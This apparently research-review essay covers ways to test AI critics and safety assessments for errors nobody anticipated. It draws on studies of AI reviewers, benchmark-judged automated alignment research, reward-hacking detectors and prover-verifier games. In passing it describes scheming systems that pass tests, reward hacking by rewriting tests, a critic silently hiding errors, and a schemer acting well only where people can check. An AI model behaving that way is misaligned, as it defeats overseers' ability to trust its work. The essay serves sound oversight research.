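A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is not scheming. Ten papers are much stronger evidence than one if they are independent, but they could all be misleading if they depend on the same assumption about how AI systems behave.

Suppose that before reading the papers, developers think there is a 50 per cent chance that the system is scheming. Each paper reports a test that a harmless system always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten of them, so after ten passes the probability that the system is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent.

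Now suppose the shared assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that in this case a scheming system passes every test. Its chance of passing all ten is then 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1, or about 10 per cent. The probability that the system is scheming falls only to about 9 per cent, roughly ninety times the earlier figure. More papers of the same kind would hardly reduce it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared assumption. Each paper could state its assumptions and limits, and developers would still make the mistake when combining the papers.

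A tester could plant this kind of error by writing several papers that depend on one doubtful assumption and asking a critic how strongly they together support a conclusion. But the tester would need to know about the assumption, and Bowkis and colleagues are most worried about connections that nobody has noticed. A critic that reviews one paper at a time also couldn't find the problem.

They expect AI systems to make such errors more common, because copies of the same system have the same training and may overlook the same things. AI systems can also write far more papers than people can, which makes shared assumptions harder to trace and leaves less time to check each paper. Most of these claims rest on argument rather than measurement, but researchers have measured how much AI reviewers resemble one another.

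Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals with reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models read the papers' preprints and had access to any supplementary files and code. The team split all the reviews into 2,960 criticisms, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating whether each was correct, important and supported by evidence.

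An AI judge then compared criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper, and the team corrected the results for the judge's error rate. Two criticisms matched if they were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. The match rate was 21 per cent for pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers and about 3 per cent for pairs from two human reviewers.

Some of that difference may come from the design. The AI reviewers could raise at most five points per paper, while human reviews averaged about nine and often included minor points. Reviewers who name only the main problems are more likely to agree. The AI reviewers also all worked from the same instructions and tools, whereas editors may choose human reviewers for their different expertise.

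The 21 per cent also describes only what the AI reviewers raised. Another of Kim and colleagues' results bears more directly on whether they miss the same things. Of the human criticisms that the scientists had rated correct, highly significant and well supported, a single AI reviewer raised 36 per cent on average. If three reviewers each missed 64 per cent independently, all three would miss about 26 per cent (0.64³). The actual figure was 41 per cent. The uncertainty is considerable, and the five-point limit increased the number of misses, but the result suggests that AI reviewers tend to overlook the same things. Adding more of them would then help less than their individual scores imply.

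About 26 per cent of the AI reviewers' criticisms appeared in none of the human reviews of the same paper, and the scientists judged 82 per cent of these to be correct. For example, GPT-5.2 read the code for a physics paper and found that the description of the paper's central method was ambiguous. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed, and admitted that they rarely check code because it takes too long.

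These results partly answer the worry about unfamiliar mistakes. An AI critic whose habits differ from a human reviewer's may catch errors that people would not look for, such as a telltale file name. The scientists could confirm most of the new criticisms once they saw them, which fits Leike and Christiano's view that checking work is often easier than producing it. But the study relied on the scientists to judge whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated, so they might have marked down a correct objection that they could not understand.

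AI reviewers had shared weaknesses too. The scientists' most common complaint was that the AI reviewers did not know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper from CERN for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, although physicists there normally keep that information within the collaboration. This kind of knowledge is hard to test with planted errors because most of it isn't written down in the paper or on any checklist.

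### Letting a benchmark decide

One response is to give AI systems only those alignment tasks for which people don't have to judge each result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner took this approach in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study done through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They chose ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery and the invention of facts. They cite the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, and reply that their study uses an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, to judge whether a method works. This choice set the scope of one study, and they don't present it as company policy.

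For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small language model, tried them, and kept improving the ones that scored best on several benchmarks. The agents could see their scores but not the test questions. Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on a benchmark the agents knew nothing about. On all ten problems, the method that had scored highest also improved the model's results on this benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

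The agents' best methods also scored higher than ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who together covered seven of the ten problems. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as fair, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best.

Benchmarks score each method without relying on human approval, so the agents have less opportunity to succeed by impressing people. But people still have to choose the benchmarks. When the agents worked to improve their score on only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise, so Chen and colleagues used several benchmarks that approached each problem differently. Someone still has to think of the relevant differences. The check for unwanted side effects has the same weakness. Its three tests covered only general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions,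 so a method that damaged some other ability could have passed.

The study also relied on another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 to review the agent's code before any training run and reject methods that broke the rules, for example by training on benchmark questions. If the two copies shared a blind spot, the reviewer could have approved a violation that the agent had not recognised as one. The hidden benchmark gave some protection, since a method that had only learned the visible benchmarks would probably have done badly on it.

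Chen and colleagues deliberately left out the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues most, such as finding ways to supervise systems whose work people can't evaluate. No benchmark can test whether an assessment has considered every important threat, because its builders have to list the threats first.

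## Ways to test for errors the tester did not think of

Benchmark builders can learn something about the errors missing from their list by deliberately leaving out a few known kinds. They can also compare less knowledgeable testers with more knowledgeable ones, have someone else write the errors, pay people to find failures of any kind, or examine how a critic reaches its verdicts.

### Leaving out kinds of error on purpose

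A tester can train a critic on some kinds of error and then test it on others. The withheld kinds are new to the critic, but the tester knows them and can score the results. If the critic does almost as well on these as on the kinds it was trained on, that gives some reason to hope it will also catch kinds nobody has thought of.

*Towards Automated Error Discovery* (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2025) reports a test like this on conversations between people and chatbots. The paper's system, SEEED, learns from examples of some kinds of error, such as ignoring a request. It then sorts new conversations by the kind of error in the chatbot's last reply, and can form new groups for errors that match none of the kinds it learned. The table gives the percentage of conversations it sorted correctly in three collections.

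| Collection | A quarter of kinds withheld: familiar | A quarter withheld: new | Three quarters withheld: familiar | Three quarters withheld: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDI-Error | 41 | 34 | 64 | 26 |
| ABCEval | 46 | 68 | 75 | 50 |
| Soda-Eval | 41 | 39 | 61 | 32 |

Random guessing would be right roughly one time in ten, so SEEED learned something that carried over to new kinds of error. With a quarter of the kinds withheld, it did nearly as well on new kinds as on familiar ones, or better. With three quarters withheld, it did much worse on the new kinds in every collection. The result therefore depends on how much of the full list is missing, which nobody knows for unconceived errors.

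Ordinary training on a list of errors carried over less well to errors not on the list. When Petrak and colleagues trained Phi-4, a small Microsoft language model, on a quarter of the kinds of error, its accuracy on those kinds roughly doubled, to between 22 and 28 per cent. Its accuracy on the other kinds rose only from 6–9 per cent to 8–15 per cent. Phi-4 often answered that it had found no error, although every conversation in the test ended in one.

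One weakness of the test is that it only asked which kind of error was present, while a real critic also has to decide whether there is an error at all. SEEED also had to be given the total number of kinds in advance. However, a language model could write a usable definition of a new kind from the conversations SEEED had grouped together. For one withheld kind, replies that ignore the other speaker, it described an "off-topic response" in terms that closely matched the human definition. People could add such descriptions to their lists.

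*VulnLLM-R* (2025) reports a better result for an AI model that looks for security weaknesses in software. Its F1 scores combine the share of real errors the model catches with the share of its reports that are right, and reach 1 only if both are perfect. On Python code, the model scored 0.719 on types of weakness absent from its training and 0.723 on the complete test. On C code, it scored 0.776 on the absent types and 0.737 overall. A version trained without reasoning lost 38 per cent of its score on the absent types in Python and 13 per cent in C, so the way a critic is trained seems to affect how well it finds types of error that were not in its training.

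Some of this success may come from withheld types that were not very new. *RESCUE* (2025), a study of AI systems that write secure code, points out that different types of weakness often share a pattern. The several types of buffer overflow, for example, all involve a program writing past the end of the memory set aside for the data. Learning one type therefore helps a critic find the others. The underlying language model had probably also been trained on descriptions of the withheld types before the team trained it to look for weaknesses. A stricter tester would withhold the whole family of related types, but the test would still cover only errors that somebody had already described.

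Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, withheld whole collections of examples. They studied *reward hacking*, in which an AI system gets a good score without doing the task, for instance by rewriting a test so that it always passes. They trained a small model to detect reward hacking on five of six public collections, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this with each collection left out in turn. They measured the chance that the detector scores a random case of reward hacking higher than a random honest case, so guessing gives 0.5.

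On average, training raised this figure from 0.859 to 0.895. But on one collection, *School of Reward Hacks*, it fell from 0.869 to 0.729, so training on the other five made the detector worse there. The format of the examples mattered even more. After training on free-form answers, the detector scored 0.997 on other free-form answers but 0.445 on multiple-choice ones, where the untrained model had scored 0.587. A tester who used only free-form answers would have thought the detector nearly perfect. The collections differ in length, format and labelling as well as in the kinds of cheating they contain, so failure to recognise new kinds of cheating doesn't fully explain these drops. But a critic may well face several of these changes at once when it meets an error its tester did not think of.

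### Novice testers and expert errors

The kinds of error withheld in these tests were new only to the critic, whereas a closer imitation of the real problem would use kinds that were new to the tester too. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that are easy for an expert to judge but hard for a non-expert, because the expert's verdict then shows where the non-expert went wrong. They want to use such tasks to measure how much AI assistance improves non-experts' judgement. The same idea could be used to check planted-error tests. Novices would stand in for today's experts, and experts would stand in for somebody who knows the errors that today's experts have not thought of.

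An experiment could run as follows:

1. Novices write down every kind of error they can think of and plant instances in a set of papers.
2. Experts plant errors in fresh copies of the same papers, using only kinds that aren't on the novices' list.
3. A second group of novices writes its own list, and the experts drop any kind that appears there, since a novice could evidently have thought of it.
4. Several critics review both sets of papers.
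5. The researchers check whether the critics that catch more of the novices' errors also catch more of the experts'.

The numbers in this table are invented, and illustrate two ways the experiment could turn out for five critics.

| Critic | Novices' errors caught (%) | Experts' errors caught, outcome 1 (%) | Experts' errors caught, outcome 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 25 | 20 |
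| C | 70 | 30 | 35 |
| D | 80 | 35 | 20 |
| E | 90 | 40 | 30 |

In outcome 1, the novices' test overstates how good every critic is but ranks them correctly. Every 10 points on it correspond to 5 points on the experts' errors, so the researchers could convert one score into the other. In outcome 2, the novices' test is useless for this purpose. Critic E catches nearly all the novices' errors but no more of the experts' errors than critic A, which came last on the novices' test.

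A real study would need more critics and many errors. If the experts planted only 20, the gap between 20 and 35 per cent would be three errors. Repeating the comparison with students, graduates and senior researchers as the testers would also be useful. If the same relation held at every step, we would have some basis for extending it one step beyond the senior researchers.

Material for the experts' half already exists. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of long answers to hard questions in subjects such as medicine, mathematics and programming, with notes on the errors in the flawed ones. The datasets are meant partly for *sandwiching*, in which researchers test methods of supervision on an AI system that is better than unaided people but worse than experts. For one dataset, of science questions, an AI model drafted 198 flawed solutions for specialists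 to revise. Recchia and colleagues asked for errors that could deceive a non-expert even after an internet search, and the specialists changed 165 of the drafts.

However, an error that is hard for a novice to spot may still be easy to imagine. Anybody can imagine that a chemistry solution uses the wrong formula, even without knowing the right one. The dataset on Lojban, an invented language with its own grammar, may be more suitable, because somebody who has never studied Lojban could guess that a sentence might be ungrammatical but couldn't list the ways it might be. On a sample of this dataset, a human expert correctly explained 87 per cent of the flaws. All the AI models tested, which were leading ones in early 2025, did well below that.

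The experts' verdicts are also less reliable than the plan assumes. Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 of the 319 medical questions as unreliable because neither of two clinicians chose the official answer. One Lojban expert argued that 18 of the Lojban questions had no correct option, while another defended the official answers. If experts disagree this often about questions with an answer key, they will disagree more about whether a study addresses the right question.

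A bigger difficulty is that an AI critic has probably read the textbooks the experts learned from. It may catch errors the novices never thought of because experts have described them in print, and it would have no such description of an error nobody has thought of. Researchers could reduce this advantage by using errors that experts first described after the critic's training ended, but there may be too few of those for a study of this size.

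### Errors written by somebody else

Testers can also let someone else choose the errors, either an independent team or an AI system with an incentive to find errors that reviewers miss. A 2024 study by Kirchner and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues describe, is an early example of the AI approach. It used a *prover-verifier game* with three players. A helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions to school mathematics problems, and a sneaky prover earned them for wrong solutions that looked convincing. A less capable verifier learned to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

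The study aimed to make AI explanations easier to check and succeeded, with a modest loss of accuracy. The sneaky prover is the interesting part for testers because nobody gave it a list of errors to make, so it could make any error that fooled the verifier, including kinds that have no name.

But somebody still has to know that the answer is wrong. The sneaky prover is rewarded only if its solution is false and convinces the verifier. In school mathematics, a computer can use an answer key to check that the solution is false. An open question, such as whether a new AI system is safe, has no answer key, so the prover could be rewarded only for persuasiveness, and a convincing correct argument would get the same reward as a convincing false one. Using another AI system to decide which arguments are false would not help with the errors that matter most here, because if that system missed an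 error, it would mark the argument as correct and the prover would get no reward.

An answer key also misses bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In one of the *FindTheFlaws* datasets, an AI model argued about whether a computer program worked, and experts found problems in 323 of 648 arguments that had reached the correct verdict. Such flaws are also hard to score. In a test on arguments of this type, experts' descriptions of the flaw matched the reference answer only 26 per cent of the time. Rewarding a prover only for wrong final answers would not encourage it to produce flaws of this kind.

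Changing who writes the errors may make little difference if the list of error types stays the same. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors of false statements in peer reviews. One AI model inserted the false statements used in training, and two others inserted new ones using the same list of types. On the main detection task, scores changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the detectors had not merely learned the first model's style. This result does not show whether they could detect a type missing from the list.

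By contrast, *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) changed the whole test. A model trained on a standard collection of insecure code was right 78 per cent of the time on that collection's own test, but only 52 per cent of the time on a separately built benchmark, barely better than guessing. The two studies cover different tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of the list. Still, a tester who wants independence should ask the other team to choose the kinds of error, the source material and the labelling rules, as well as to write the errors.

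Critics trained on artificial errors can also learn the peculiarities of those errors. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) compared two critics that look for misquoted figures in AI answers about tables. The critic trained on artificial errors improved mainly on answers resembling its training examples, and became worse than before training on financial documents and on answers by a different kind of model. The other critic, trained on real mistakes by a single model on a single set of questions, scored 78 out of 100 across all the tests, compared with 70 for an untrained critic.

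*HalluPeer* reports a more hopeful result, though a small one. Annotators read 1,161 real reviews and found 20 false statements, and a detector trained only on artificial ones caught all 20. Its false alarm rate was 22 per cent. If that is the share of sound reviews it flagged, it raised about 250 false alarms, and only one flag in 14 was correct.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a version of this method for research by AI systems. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in a set of research papers, while another team tried to catch them with AI help. Recording which errors got past each form of review would produce a catalogue of errors that people find hard to catch. The agent could also put the same doubtful assumption in several papers, a kind of error that tests on single papers leave out.

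### Paying people to find failures of any kind

A tester can also pay people for any failures they find, instead of specifying the errors in advance. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost did this in a game called *Beat the Machine*, which they described in 2015. The machine was a program that sorted web pages, for example by whether they contained hate speech, so that advertisers could avoid the objectionable ones. Players searched for pages the program would get wrong, and they earned more for mistakes it made confidently. They found more errors than the usual checks did, especially confident ones. Many of these errors belonged to whole areas that the program had missed.

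Two years later Lakkaraju, Kamar, Caruana and Horvitz automated part of the search. They studied programs trained on unrepresentative examples. If all the dogs in the training pictures are black and the cats are white or brown, the program may confidently call a white dog a cat. Their method grouped similar cases, asked a person to label a few from each group, and then concentrated on the groups where mistakes turned up. With the same number of labels, it found more of these confident mistakes than simpler searches did.

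A critic's overseers could run a similar game by paying players for papers that contain a serious error but that the critic has passed as sound. The payment could rise with the critic's confidence. Nobody would need to list the kinds of error first, and a player could specialise in papers with bad research questions. A single convincing example would be enough to prove that the critic misses a kind of error.

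However, it can't provide a detection rate, because players look where they expect to win. Fifty finds in a month might mean that the critic is poor or that the players were ingenious. Finding none is weak evidence that the critic is good unless the players were skilled and well paid. A player must also persuade a judge that the error is real, which is easy for a white dog but would have been hard for the streak bias in 1990.

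Open searches of written work have the same problem. For the part of *FindTheFlaws* that covers law, surgery and Lojban, experts read AI-written arguments one sentence at a time and noted anything that seemed illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong. At least one expert objected to 2,786 of the 4,843 sentences. For 890 of these, only one expert objected, and Recchia and colleagues labelled them ambiguous and left them out of their tests. This was sensible, since many of the lone objections must have been mistakes, but it would also have excluded any real error that only one expert could see.

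Teams sometimes search for errors of any kind to argue that their list is complete. *ToolCritic* (2025) presents a critic trained on eight kinds of mistake that AI assistants make when using software tools. In a study of the assistants' mistakes, human evaluators found none outside the eight kinds. This is encouraging for a narrow task, but people who already know the eight categories may put an unusual mistake in the closest one.

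*GRACE* (2026) avoids this by starting without categories. An AI model wrote free-form criticisms of reasoning about a given text, and the researchers then sorted these into eight groups. When a second model criticised the same reasoning, its comments fitted well into the existing groups. This could mean either that the eight groups cover nearly everything that goes wrong in such reasoning or that both models overlook the same things.

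### Judging how a critic works

All these methods score what a critic reports. Carlsmith calls this *output-focused* evaluation and contrasts it with *process-focused* evaluation, which looks at whoever or whatever produced the output. A reader can judge a textbook on string theory by working through its claims, or by asking how good its authors are and whether other physicists have checked it. Most people combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because most people couldn't invent one, but the same story would be much weaker evidence from a superintelligent suspect.

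Evaluating how a critic works is most useful when the critic reports no errors, because it can show how thoroughly the critic looked. If one critic approves a statistical study after only reading it, and another approves it after rerunning the analysis on simulated data, the second approval is much stronger evidence that the study is sound, regardless of how the two scored on planted sign errors. An overseer could ask for records of this work, including which calculations the critic repeated and which cited papers it opened.

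Somebody has to read those records, which can be very long. Quan and colleagues also tested existing AI models as detectors of reward hacking. Of the models tested on all six collections, the four strongest were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two collections that contained long records of AI agents using tools. Those two collections differ from the rest in other ways too, so length may not be the only reason.

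An AI system's written reasoning was not enough on its own either. On a fixed set of 800 cases, one detector scored 0.977 with the full record, 0.950 with the reasoning removed, and 0.645 with the reasoning alone. Some records may have contained little reasoning, but an overseer who reads only a critic's explanation of its own work could still miss most of the important information.

Records cover what a critic did on one paper. To trust it on work that nobody can check, people need evidence about how its abilities carry over from easier work, and Carlsmith describes two sources. One is its behaviour at several levels of difficulty. If people can judge physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success on level 2 is some evidence that it will do well on level 3. The other source is tools that reveal what is happening inside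 an AI system. If these could establish that a system was trying its best to produce good work, people would have a reason to trust work they couldn't judge directly.

A critic can try as hard as possible to find errors and still miss one because it lacks the idea needed to recognize it. The researchers who repeated the hot-hand study were presumably honest and careful, but they used the biased measure anyway. Evidence about a critic's motives helps with a different danger, that the critic notices an error and keeps quiet. Carlsmith gives the example of a manager whose checks catch an employee's innocent bugs but not deliberately hidden ones. Those checks are good enough if the manager also has reason to believe the employee isn't hiding any.

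Comparing levels of difficulty is more relevant to a critic's competence, but a scheming system could defeat it by doing well at the levels people can check and behaving differently above them. Even with an honest system, the step from level 2 to level 3 may be unlike the step from level 1 to level 2. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can't directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task if they can't evaluate performance on it. People would then need either to understand AI systems well enough to predict the result or to find a better way to judge the harder task. Bowkis and colleagues regard both as open research problems.
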